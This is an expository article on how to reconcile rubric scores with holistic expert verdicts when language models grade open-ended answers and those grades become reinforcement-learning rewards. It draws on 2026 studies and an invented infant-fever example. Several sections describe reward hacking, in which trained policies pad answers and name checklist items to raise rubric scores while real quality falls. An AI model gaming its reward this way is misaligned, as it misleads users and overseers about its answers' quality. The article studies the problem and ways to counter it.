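# Arbitration when rubric scores and holistic expert verdicts disagree

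## What are the two verdicts, and what does it mean to arbitrate between them?

Examiners, physicians and developers of language models often grade the same piece of open-ended work in two ways. They score it against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for the task that they check separately, and add up the results. They also read the work as a whole and give a holistic verdict, an overall judgment not computed from criterion scores. When the two conflict, an arbitration rule is the procedure that turns the rubric total and the holistic verdict into one final score or ranking. Using the rubric total as the final score is also an arbitration rule, even where nobody has thought of it as one.

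The problem is older than language models. Holistic grading prevailed in many parts of higher education until the mid-1990s. *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* (Sadler, 2009) describes a steady swing since then towards grading by criteria, which was meant to make grades less arbitrary and to show students the grounds for them. Now the grader is often a language model, called a judge, and the grades are often used to train another model, called the policy.

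### Two ways of arriving at a score

In what Sadler calls analytic grading, the assessor judges the work separately on each criterion and then combines the judgments, usually with a formula. In holistic grading, the assessor notices whatever stands out, forms an impression of the whole work, maps that impression directly to a grade, and gives reasons afterwards. A rubric assesses a work's individual qualities, meaning its properties, which Sadler distinguishes from the quality of the work as a whole.

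The formula for combining them is simple. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, write it, for a rubric of *k* criteria, as

$$\text{rubric total} = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j c_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion *j*, and $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. Dividing by the sum of the weights keeps the total between 0 and 1, so that a task with seven criteria and a task with twenty are on the same scale. Faults need a small adjustment. Gunjal and colleagues phrase them positively ("avoids misinformation"), so that a response earns the weight by staying clear of the fault. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, allow negative weights instead and credit the absolute value of the weight when the fault is absent, which comes to the same thing.

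The weights are somebody's choice. Gunjal and colleagues set theirs by hand, with 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for a pitfall. (They also tried handing the whole rubric to a judge and asking for a single score, which they call implicit aggregation, as against the explicit sum above.)

A prominent set of such rubrics in medicine comes from HealthBench, a public benchmark of 5,000 health conversations. According to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians across 60 countries helped develop the benchmark, and physicians wrote the criteria.

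### An invented case

Suppose a parent tells a medical chatbot that their two-month-old has a fever. The rubric has four criteria, and there are three responses to grade. The case, the weights and the expert's verdicts are invented to illustrate the arithmetic, and none of this is medical guidance.

| | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go for urgent care now (weight 5) | not met | met, clearly | met, but at the end of a very long answer |
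| How to take the temperature (2) | met | not met | met |
| Fluids (2) | met | not met | met |
| Warning signs (1) | met | not met | met |
| **Rubric total** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| **Expert's holistic verdict** | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

The rubric total ranks C first and leaves A and B tied. The expert ranks B first, C second and A last. Response A reaches 0.5 by compensation, which means that the criteria it meets make up for one it fails. Its three lesser items weigh 2 + 2 + 1, as much as the instruction it lacks. The expert doesn't think they make up for that instruction, because a parent who reads A learns to use a thermometer but may well stay at home, while one who reads B goes to a hospital despite knowing little about fevers. C contains everything, but a parent has to read to the last paragraph to get it all.

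*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) compared human overall scores with human criterion scores for the same texts. It used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two sets of scores put every pair of texts in the same order and −1 when they reverse every pair. On three sets of school essays, tau was between 0.59 and 0.68. Those figures probably understate the agreement, because the overall and criterion scores came from separate datasets whose criteria only partly overlapped. A cleaner comparison used answers to written instructions, where the same three expert annotators gave both kinds of score and both covered the same requirements. Tau was 0.53, which would mean that the scores put roughly one pair in four in opposite orders if there were no ties. The criterion score in that dataset was the unweighted share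 of requirements met, and better weights might reduce the disagreement.

Agreement between the two verdicts can also be weaker evidence than it seems. Bloxham, Boyd and Orr (2011), in *Mark my words*, had twelve lecturers from two universities think aloud while they graded two written assignments. The lecturers judged holistically. Many did not use the written criteria, and those who did mostly turned to them afterwards, to refine, check or justify a grade they had already reached. A criterion score produced this way restates the holistic verdict, so a match between the two does not confirm either. The second verdict adds information only if the grader reaches it separately, which is why one would use a rubric-free judge, who gives a holistic verdict without seeing the rubric.

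### Three causes of disagreement

Two independent verdicts can conflict because the rubric has gaps, because it was applied incorrectly, or because the holistic verdict is wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish the first two causes.

**The rubric omits something that matters.** The invented rubric has no criterion for length or for where the urgent instruction appears, so C loses no points for burying it. Mahmoud and colleagues argue that such gaps are hard to close because rubric writers can list the facts and disclaimers an answer should include, but can hardly list all the ways it can become misleading, bloated, tangential or overconfident. A rubric can also omit how its criteria relate to each other. This one lists the instruction that A lacks, but has no rule that advice on fluids counts for little without it.

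Sadler argues that even if assessors graded every student's work both holistically and with a rubric, without error, the two methods would still give many works different grades, because preset criteria often miss what is special about a particular piece. If he is right, better graders will not eliminate the conflicts. He assumes there is a "true" appraisal that both methods approximate, and concedes that this raises the question of what such an appraisal could be. Arbitration needs a similar assumption. It tries to determine what the expert means by a good answer, and any single verdict from the expert is only evidence of that.

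**A criterion was graded wrongly.** Judges differ a great deal in how well they apply a rubric. Before any training, Mahmoud and colleagues had candidate judges grade responses to 1,000 medical prompts, then compared their grades on each criterion with the majority vote of three frontier models. GPT-5 agreed with the majority on 92.6% of criteria, GPT-4o-mini on 82.9%, and Qwen3-30B-A3B on 61.9%. Nearly all of Qwen's disagreements came from giving credit when the majority did not, which happened in 37.1% of all its judgments. Because the reference grades also came from models, these figures measure agreement with better judges rather than accuracy.

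Rubric scores also depend on how the judge is asked. Huynh and colleagues found that when GPT-4o graded all of an instruction's requirements in one call, its answers leaned heavily towards "yes" and its tau with human annotators was 0.17. Grading each requirement in a separate call raised tau to 0.46. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a related effect, in which a judge's decision on one criterion changes depending on which other criteria are in the request, even when the response is the same.

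Often a criterion has no right answer against which to call a grade wrong. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether a response met a given criterion, and the physicians split in 22.5% of cases. Differences in strictness between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in their grades, the identity of the criterion explained another 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% was specific to the case. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing in the conversation multiplied the odds of a split by about 2.5, while genuine medical uncertainty left them unchanged. So a good part of what looks like misgrading comes from criteria that competent people can apply either way, and clearer, more complete case write-ups can prevent some of this disagreement.

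**The holistic verdict is itself biased or inconsistent.** The best-known problem is the halo effect, in which one salient impression influences the judgment of everything else. The survey *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* (2026) gives it as a reason why educational assessment adopted rubrics. The halo effect can also distort criterion scores, so *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has its judges take criteria one at a time. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a pre-registered audit of essay scoring, measured this distortion as the correlation between scores for different traits that remains after allowing for the essay's overall quality. The correlation averaged 0.26 across twelve judges and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. It is unclear whether human raters do better. The judges showed more halo than the less halo-prone group of humans in a first comparison, but the result reversed in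 a check where judges and humans scored the same traits.

Surface features of the text can also bias grades. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and machines grade legal answers, collects evidence that human examiners give higher grades to answers that are longer, more legible or use more legal jargon, and that their grades drift towards a grade they have already seen. Language models also give longer answers higher grades.

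Inconsistency differs from bias and is easier to correct. Nagl cites a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. The reliability of a single professor's grade was 0.58, on a scale where 1 means that it makes no difference who grades. The reliability of the average of all 17 grades was 0.96. Averaging reduces the effect of individual quirks, but it doesn't remove a preference that all the graders share, so if all 17 favored long answers, the average grades would be just as biased toward them.

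The holistic verdict is still not the weaker of the two in general. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) generated answers to 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality and asked practising attorneys to assess them. When the attorneys compared answers in pairs, their judgments matched the intended order with an average rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.15 for their rubric scores. Nagl points out that the three levels came from prompting and moved every dimension of quality together, which favours an overall impression, and that nobody had validated the rubrics against graded answers. Comparing two answers is also easier than placing one on a scale, as the expert does in the invented case.

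### Why the cause decides the correction

Response C, with a rubric score of 1.0 and an expert score of 0.4, can illustrate all three causes of disagreement if we change the reason for the gap. In the version described above, the rubric doesn't check where the urgent instruction appears, the expert is right, and C's score should come down. Adding a criterion for the instruction's position would prevent the same error in similar cases. Regrading the four existing criteria would not help, because the judge graded them correctly.

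Now suppose C's last line had been only a suggestion that the parent might like to have the baby seen at some point, and the judge had credited this as urgent advice. The rubric would then be fine, and the remedy would be to regrade that one criterion, which brings the total down to 0.5. An override, which replaces the rubric total with the holistic verdict, would give 0.4. That is close to the right score, but the judge would keep making the same mistake on responses that no expert reviewed.

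Or suppose the instruction was in C's first line, and the expert, tired after a long day, marked the answer down for being tedious. Then the score should stay at 1.0, or slightly lower if length deserves a small penalty, because an override would make the score reflect the expert's fatigue.

The two numbers are the same in all three stories. A rule that uses only those numbers must treat the stories alike, so it is in effect a guess about which cause is most common in the material at hand. Someone could instead read the answer again to find the cause, but then arbitration also involves deciding whether the rereading is worth the effort.

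Real conflicts can be hard to diagnose even after the fact. Nagl reports a Polish study of the exam for the public-procurement appeals board, in which a judge had both the examining committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis. The judge gave three model-written judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100, while the committee gave them 8 to 37 and failed all three for cardinal errors. The criteria may have lacked a rule that one such error fails the whole paper, or the judge may have missed the errors despite having the correct analysis. Nagl favours defining cardinal errors in advance, but notes that nobody has tested whether this would have caught the three judgments. The gap of at least 48 points in each case is strong evidence that arbitration is needed, but gives almost no indication of which repair would work.

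### When the final score becomes a reward

A one-off evaluation applies the arbitration rule to responses that already exist, so a bad rule only misgrades some of them. In training, the final score is a reward, so the rule also affects which responses the policy writes next.

The method that both Gunjal and colleagues and Mahmoud and colleagues use is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The policy writes several responses to one prompt, 16 of them in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, and the judge scores each. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the quantity that drives the update, the advantage of response *i*:

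$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of response *i*, *G* is the number of responses in the group, and std is the standard deviation of their rewards. *OR Else* (2026) explains that a positive advantage means a response scored above the group mean. Training makes such responses more likely and those below the mean less likely, in proportion to their distance from the mean.

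If the three fever responses form one group and the rubric total is the reward, the mean is 0.67 and the advantages are +1.41 for C and −0.71 each for A and B. The policy learns to write more like C and to avoid A and B equally, even though B is the expert's favourite and A never mentions urgent care. With the expert's verdict as the reward, the mean is 0.5 and the advantages are +1.36 for B, −0.34 for C and −1.02 for A, so the advantages of B and C change sign.

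*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the advantage depends entirely on how a response compares with others to the same prompt. Adding 0.2 to every score in a group changes nothing, so an arbitration rule affects training only if it changes the order or spacing of scores within the group. Because the formula divides by the standard deviation, it magnifies small differences when the scores in a group are nearly identical. An adjustment that an examiner would regard as trivial can then have a large effect on training.

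Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises the measured reward while moving away from the quality that the reward was meant to measure. It happens because training strengthens whatever scores well, and it requires no intention to cheat. Mahmoud and colleagues measured the effect for rubric totals and stress that the risk grows during training, since a rubric can become easier to exploit as the policy adapts to it. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) likewise reports that hacking sets in late, and that scores taken only at the end of a run miss the decline.

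This changes which errors are tolerable, because a rule used in training has to stay accurate on the responses it encourages. Suppose a rule is right 49 times in 50, and the fiftieth time it overrates a long answer that buries its main point. That may be good enough for a one-off evaluation. But a policy in training occasionally produces such an answer by chance, gets an unusually high reward for it, and becomes a little more likely to produce another. After enough updates, such answers may become the norm, and the rule will then be wrong much more often than it was on the untrained policy's responses. The same would happen under a rule that let a holistic verdict decide, if the judge favored long answers.

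The contrast is one of degree. Students in the schemes Sadler discusses know the criteria before they start writing and presumably write to them. But students adapt over months, and an examiner can notice. Gunjal and colleagues' medical dataset has about 20,000 prompts, so a single pass with 16 responses per prompt produces about 320,000 responses to score. No panel of physicians could read them all, so in training the holistic verdict will nearly always come from another model, with whatever biases that model has.

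## What goes wrong when the rubric total always decides?

The simplest arbitration rule ignores the holistic verdict and takes the rubric total as the final score. It is attractive because anyone can check the arithmetic, an examiner can answer a complaint by pointing to the criterion where marks were lost, and nobody has to pay for a second reading. For the fever question, the rule gives C 1.0, and A and B 0.5 each. The expert's objection that C buries the urgent instruction does not affect the score, and training reinforces C.

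In 2026 several teams measured what happens to a model after hundreds of such updates. They agree that the model learns to meet more criteria and that, in medicine, its answers get worse by other measures. They disagree about why, which affects whether the solution is to write better criteria or to combine the existing ones differently.

### Fuller answers that rubric-free judges reject

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science prompts. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a large collection written by language models. In each field, they used a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, for one run and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, for the other. The strong judge agreed with a panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) on about 92% of criteria. After training, in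 which the panel had no part, its members compared the trained model's answers with the untrained model's, once with the rubric and once without.

In the strong-judge medical run, a panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when judging without it. Both methods produced a winner on 432 of the 500 prompts. On 304 of those, the panel chose the trained model when it used the rubric and the untrained model when it didn't. The reverse happened on 8.

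With training, the model learned to write answers like C. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The rubric-free judges also rated each answer on a seven-point scale. Their ratings for completeness rose by 1.07 points with training, but conciseness fell by 2.91, relevance by 1.10, factual correctness by 0.85 and safety by 0.15. Overall quality fell by 1.02.

These judges were, however, told to rate the five separate qualities before giving an overall score, to count false claims, and to rank a long list with several errors below a shorter answer with none. That is a sensible way to read medical advice, but it disadvantages the kind of answer that rubric training produces. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) show in *Eat Your Precision* how much the prompt's wording can matter. One of their models won 20.7% of comparisons with its untrained version under this same prompt and 88.6%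 under a different one. They did not report results under the second prompt for models trained on a plain rubric total, so the 78.4% figure deserves less trust than the direction of the result.

Mahmoud and colleagues trace the reversal to what the rubrics contain. They had a model sort 12,956 criteria by what the judge has to check. Presence criteria, which a response meets by containing something, carried 90.2% of the weight. Absence criteria, which it meets by avoiding faults, carried 8.6%, and the rest fitted neither class. Training raised the share of presence criteria met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Criteria for safety disclaimers showed the biggest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%, probably because a model can append the same disclaimer to nearly any answer. The fever rubric is an extreme case, with four presence criteria and no absence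 criteria.

HealthBench, whose rubrics physicians wrote, provides a partial check of the researchers' explanation. Its rubrics give 76.1% of their weight to presence and 22.5% to the absence of faults, and the same trained model's overall quality on HealthBench fell by only 0.24 points. The more balanced rubric coincided with a smaller loss, as the explanation predicts, but HealthBench also differs from RubricHub in other ways. The researchers call their evidence correlational and ran each configuration only once.

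### Credit for things the answer does not contain

Mahmoud and colleagues also measured misgrading separately from gaps in the rubric. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so by the end the panel rejected most of the policy's apparent new gains. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

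A trend in scores is better evidence than their level at one point. *Rubric Dropout* argues that this holds for any comparison with a stronger judge, because the stronger judge can also be wrong, but a constant bias in it cannot make two curves drift apart. However, if a judge has a constant dislike of long answers and the answers grow longer during training, the curves will still separate.

The wrong credits fall into three types of similar size. In 36.0% of 53,447 cases, the judge gave credit when the answer met only part of a criterion that had several parts. In 34.6%, it treated something the answer only implied as stated. In the remaining 29.4%, it accepted a related point, or just the right topic, in place of the precise claim. For the fever rubric, this would mean accepting "call your doctor in the morning" as an instruction to go for urgent care now. The weak judge gave about seven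 times as many wrong credits as the strong one, but the proportions of the three types were nearly the same, so a better judge seems to make fewer mistakes of the same kinds.

Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, tested the credits directly. They had GPT-5.5 delete everything that a given criterion required from 1,000 training responses, then graded the responses again. GPT-4o-mini still gave 82.0% of its original credits, and GPT-5.4-mini gave 69.8%. After a control edit that removed only generic remarks and left the required content alone, the figures were 93.1% and 95.0%. The deletions reduced credits more than the control edit did, but by less than anyone training on those scores would want.

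One such mistake can reverse the direction of an update. Suppose the judge wrongly credits response A with giving the urgent instruction because A mentions that doctors see many babies with fevers. A's total rises from 0.5 to 1.0, and its advantage from −0.71 to +0.71, so training now makes A more likely. B, the only response that puts the instruction first, gets an advantage of −1.41.

Someone who has to use a weak judge can at least try to stop training in time, and Mahmoud and colleagues propose a check for this that needs no second judge. They show the policy the rubric, let it write answers, and then compute how probable those answers are under the policy without the rubric. The gap between the probabilities with and without the rubric shrinks as the policy learns what the rubric asks for. Under the weak judge, the training reward kept rising to the end, but this measure changed direction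 within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked. The check cannot reveal a fault that the rubric omits, because it uses answers written to the rubric as its standard.

In medicine, replacing the weak judge with the strong one more than halved the fall in overall quality. But the 78.4% above comes from the strong-judge run, so misgrading cannot be the only problem.

### Why a sum favours cheap criteria

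*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) starts from the same reversal and attributes it to adding up the rubric scores. In its experiments, two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, were trained on RubricHub's medical prompts and tested on HealthBench in two ways. Coverage, the figure that published work usually reports, is the score on the criteria specific to each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians agreed on and that were never used in training. These criteria assess whether the response makes the right decision for the user, for instance whether it clearly states an emergency referral.

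For the 4B model, training on the rubric total raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0, averaged over three runs. The 8B model's appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. In a repeat of the 4B runs with regular checkpoints, most of the drop came within the first 50 of 300 steps, when appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9.

Physicians wrote the appropriateness criteria, but a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, applied them. On HealthBench's set of physician-graded answers, it scored 0.62 on balanced F1, a measure of agreement with a maximum of 1, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. It did worst on criteria about complex responses, where it scored 0.45 and physicians scored 0.57. Scores also fell under two other judges, from 78.0 to 69.8 with Doubao-lite, a relative of the training judge, and from 33.7 to 14.4 with GPT-5.6-luna. The direction of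 the change therefore looks reliable, but its size is uncertain.

One test prompt was "My baby has a fever." The model trained on the sum replied with 10,890 characters, and the judge marked both physicians' criteria for that case as unmet. One criterion requires that the emergency referral not be so verbose or indirect that it distracts the user from seeking care. Response C would fail this criterion for the same reason.

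The argument against the sum is short. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the policy's response meets criterion *i*, and $R$ the rubric total. The expected reward and the gain from improving on one criterion are

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \frac{\sum_i w_i p_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad \frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

The gain depends only on the criterion's weight, not on how hard the criterion is to meet or whether the rest of the response makes it useful. In the fever rubric, raising the chance of the urgent instruction by ten percentage points adds 0.05 to the expected total, and so does raising the chances of the three lesser items by ten points each. A small model only sometimes has the clinical judgment to recognise an emergency, but it can give advice about fluids with little difficulty, so the second 0.05 is far easier for a policy to gain. The reward therefore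 favours compensation, though the derivation does not prove that training will lead to it.

*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) makes the related objection that a sum treats the rubric as an unordered checklist, so an item earns credit even when the response lacks something the item depends on. The paper proposes using a graph of these dependencies to adjust each criterion's score in light of the others.

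One consequence of the claim about easily met criteria can be checked without training a model. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports how the reward, on a 100-point scale, changed when the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases were edited, with each edit imitating a habit of trained policies. Naming a concrete item from the checklist without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Naming only the topic had almost no effect (−0.4), nor did recommending a risky test that the case did not call for (+0.3). Deleting the most important recommendation lowered the reward by just 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase raised it. If the effects are additive, an answer that leaves out the most important recommendation but names one more checklist item would score about six points higher than the original.

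### Groups that must hold together

The paper's alternative, ProRubric, sorts the criteria of each rubric into two to five groups before training begins. One training prompt comes from someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, and its rubric has 32 criteria. ProRubric turns these into four groups: recognising the emergency (weight 59), explaining possible causes (118), describing the expected examinations (36) and communicating clearly (20). The weights are the sums of the original ones, but a group now earns its weight only if everything in it holds:

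$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\sum_k \tilde{w}_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k \tilde{w}_k}, \qquad \tilde{w}_k = \sum_{i \in I_k} |w_i|.$$

$I_k$ is the set of criteria in group *k*, and $q_i$ is 1 if the response meets criterion *i* (or avoids it, when the criterion describes a fault) and 0 otherwise. If any $q_i$ is 0, the product is zero. In practice, the judge reads a description of the whole group and returns one yes or no instead of computing the product.

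If the criteria hold independently of one another, which is an idealisation, the gain from improving on criterion *i*, with $p_i$ now the probability that $q_i = 1$, becomes

$$\text{gain}_i = \frac{\tilde{w}_k}{W} \times \prod_{j \neq i} p_j.$$

Here $W$ is the combined weight of all the groups, and the product, taken over the other criteria in group *k*, is the probability that the policy meets all of them. In a group of four criteria, if the policy meets each of the other three 20% of the time, the product is 0.008, and a reminder about fluids adds almost nothing to the expected reward. If it meets each of them 90% of the time, the product is 0.729, and the reminder adds about ninety times as much. The policy therefore gains more from completing a group than from meeting scattered criteria. The drawback is a sparse reward signal. When ProRubric's developers merged all the criteria into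 a single group, about two thirds of the sets of responses sampled for one prompt received identical rewards, and GRPO learns nothing from such sets.

Grouping cannot punish a fault that no criterion mentions, so each description also contains a failure clause. In the car-accident rubric, the emergency group earns nothing if the answer presents the situation as non-urgent, and the group on causes earns nothing if the answer settles on a definite diagnosis. Because the clause cancels the whole group, a policy cannot earn the credit back with more material in that group. (A gate on a single essential criterion applies the same idea more narrowly.)

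The test edits show that both parts work to a degree. Grouping the criteria without changing their wording turned a gain of 7.3 points for naming an item into a loss of 0.3. With the rewritten groups and failure clauses, naming an item raised the score by 2.2 points, which is not clearly different from zero, and a needless test lowered it by 5.8. But deleting the key recommendation still lowered the score by only 2.2 points under ProRubric, probably because the untrained model's answers had often already scored zero on the relevant group and could not lose more points there.

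In the fever example, no grouping of the four criteria puts B, the expert's favourite, first. If the urgent instruction and the warning signs form one group (weight 6) and the thermometer and fluids form another (weight 4), C still gets 1.0 and A gets 0.4. B gets 0 because it omits the warning signs and so loses the credit for sending the parent to hospital. A failure clause against burying the urgent instruction lowers C to 0.4, level with A and still ahead of B. If the urgent instruction has its own group, the totals are the same as under the sum, and the failure clause then leaves all three responses at 0.5. Grouping changes how criteria combine but not the criteria or their weights, and this rubric includes more than the expert thinks a parent needs.

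### What the ablations separate

ProRubric retrained the 4B model, changing one feature of the reward at a time. All figures are averages of three runs, except the untrained model's.

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum of criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum, with half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Sum, with revised weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
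| Same criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Whole checklist scored at once | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for groups | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| Sum, plus one criterion for appropriateness | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| ProRubric, plus the same criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 |

Length is a poor explanation for the low appropriateness score. Halving the response limit shortened the answers by 42% and left appropriateness at 27.1. Those answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so the test doesn't show how really short answers would score. But ProRubric's answers were longer, at 9,800 characters against 6,800, and scored almost ten points higher.

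Better weights didn't help either. The revised rubric tripled the weight of critical criteria, removed formatting items and duplicates, and penalised needless tests, but appropriateness ended slightly lower. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) offer a possible reason in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*. A criterion's effective weight is its assigned weight multiplied by the gap between the average scores that the judge gives to responses that meet it and responses that don't. Suppose the urgent instruction has weight 5, and the judge credits it in 95% of the answers that contain it and 65% of those that lack it. Its effective weight is 5 × 0.30 = 1.5, less than that of a fluids item with weight 2 that the judge grades reliably. Equalising the gaps doesn't solve the problem, because it also magnifies the noise in criteria that the judge grades badly. In one of their tests, it reduced the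 share of response groups ranked in exactly the right order from 75.3% to 70.3%.

Every scheme in which the judge no longer scored each criterion alone helped. The strict all-or-nothing rule seems inessential, because partial credit for groups did about as well. The failure clauses accounted for 2.3 points, less than the spread between ProRubric's own runs. These results don't quite fit the formula for groups, which relies on one miss cancelling everything. It may matter more that the judge has to consider several requirements together and ask whether the answer accomplishes something.

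All of the variants remain well below the untrained model's 54.1. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes this as a trade-off, since the untrained model gives cautious answers that fail most of the specific criteria. The paper also points out that ProRubric still adds up its groups, so extra material still raises the total, and its answers are three times as long as the untrained model's. Judges working without a rubric disagreed on whether the result is an improvement. With ties and inconsistent decisions excluded, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 33.1% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 80.2%.

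Two further controls show that the collapse comes from training the model too hard towards the rubric total. A strong penalty for departing from the untrained model brought appropriateness back to 49.3, but coverage then barely rose (28.4). When the developers instead fine-tuned the model to imitate RubricHub's example answers, with no reward at all, appropriateness rose to 66.3 and coverage matched ProRubric's. RubricHub's makers had chosen each example as the best of six by rubric score, so selecting the highest total from a few answers did no visible harm, while hundreds of updates towards a higher total did a great deal. Imitation lowered some other scores, including a 5.7-point drop on a medical licensing-style test, but in this experiment it beat every rubric reward on appropriateness.

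### Missing criteria or faulty addition?

Mahmoud and colleagues say that the rubrics leave out too many faults, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* says that the criteria are mostly fine and the problem is adding them up. The fever example has both problems, because an omission lets C score too high and compensation lets A tie with B. A real rubric can also have both, so it is useful to ask how much each contributes.

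The clearest evidence against summing the scores comes from grouping the criteria without changing their wording. This recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost by summing, and the gain was similar with GPT-5.6-luna. Scoring the whole checklist at once recovered slightly more, but that is weaker evidence because a judge giving one overall score can mark an answer down for faults not on the list. Grouping the criteria still left about two thirds of the loss.

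An appendix to the same paper contains good evidence for the other side. Adding one fixed criterion to the ordinary sum raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as grouping did. The criterion was that the response should answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. Adding it to ProRubric gave 43.1, the best result of any rubric in the table, which suggests that the two repairs fix partly different things. However, the new criterion covers nearly the same things as the physicians' criteria, so the test favours it. It also carried a lot of weight, between a sixth and a third of the new total.

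Ryu and colleagues tried both kinds of repair on RubricHub's medical prompts, with the same base model that Mahmoud and colleagues had used. The model trained on the plain sum beat its untrained version in 3.1% of rubric-free comparisons. Adding two general criteria to the sum, one for necessity and one for factual correctness, raised this to 4.3%. Weighting the criteria about faults more heavily raised it to 8.5%. The repairs hardly worked, even though they are close to the remedies that the omission diagnosis suggests first.

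Their own method treats the rubric total as recall, the share of the desired content that the answer covers, and adds a measure of precision, the share of the answer's sentences that are both necessary and correct. The reward is the harmonic mean of the two,

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}},$$

which stays low if either one is low. The model trained on it won 68.0% of comparisons and kept most of the gain in coverage.

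The failure of extra criteria in the sum and the success of a non-additive formula don't show that addition is the problem. Ryu and colleagues also trained on the simple average of precision and recall, which is a sum, and the answers did not fill up with padding. Precision was slightly higher than with the harmonic mean (55.3% against 53.2%) and coverage was lower (26.2% against 32.5%). So an additive reward can keep a policy from padding its answers if the missing quality makes up half of the reward and the judge measures it sentence by sentence. Two yes-or-no items in a list of about thirty have too little weight, and if nearly every response fails them, they don't help distinguish responses during training.

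The harmonic mean fixes only one of the two faults in scoring the fever question. Suppose every sentence in A and B is necessary and correct, but only one in five is in C. Then C falls from 1.0 to 0.33, while A and B both get 0.67. Padding no longer raises the score, but the answer that never mentions urgent care still ties with the one that opens with it. The omission diagnosis explains more of what goes wrong with C, and compensation explains what goes wrong with A.

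### Science and writing

Training on the rubric total can make responses worse even when merely naming an item usually doesn't change the reward. In the ProRubric experiments, science rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria per question and asked for real work, such as deriving a threshold energy, and 195 of 300 edits that merely named an item left the reward unchanged. ProRubric compared fields using four general criteria: whether the response deals with the main request first, fits the user's situation, leaves out what doesn't help, and separates what is known from what is uncertain. Training on the total lowered scores on these criteria by 28.9 points in medicine and 11.2 in science. The science rubrics rewarded correct material that nobody had asked for, and the policy supplied it.

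Regrouping the criteria without rewording them did little there, recovering 2.6 points in the one run reported. Scoring the whole checklist at once recovered between 0.5 and 3.2 points, and rewriting each criterion separately in ProRubric's style and summing the scores recovered about 2. ProRubric, which groups the criteria, rewrites them and adds failure clauses, recovered 7.5. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* concedes that wording also matters in science. Because failure clauses cover faults that the original criteria left out, this result also gives some support to the omission view.

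It is unclear whether the sum made the science answers worse. Judging without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 1.2% of decided pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 90.3%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro detected the padding but gave more weight to the extra completeness. When it graded redundancy separately, it passed at most 1% of the trained model's answers that it had preferred, compared with 35% to 42% of the untrained model's answers. Other rubric-free judges found a moderate loss. The trained model won 37.6% of comparisons in the strong-judge science run of Mahmoud and colleagues, and 38.6% in that of Ryu and colleagues. Readers who ask about a research literature want some breadth, so an expert could agree with either DeepSeek-V4-Pro or GPT-5.6-luna.

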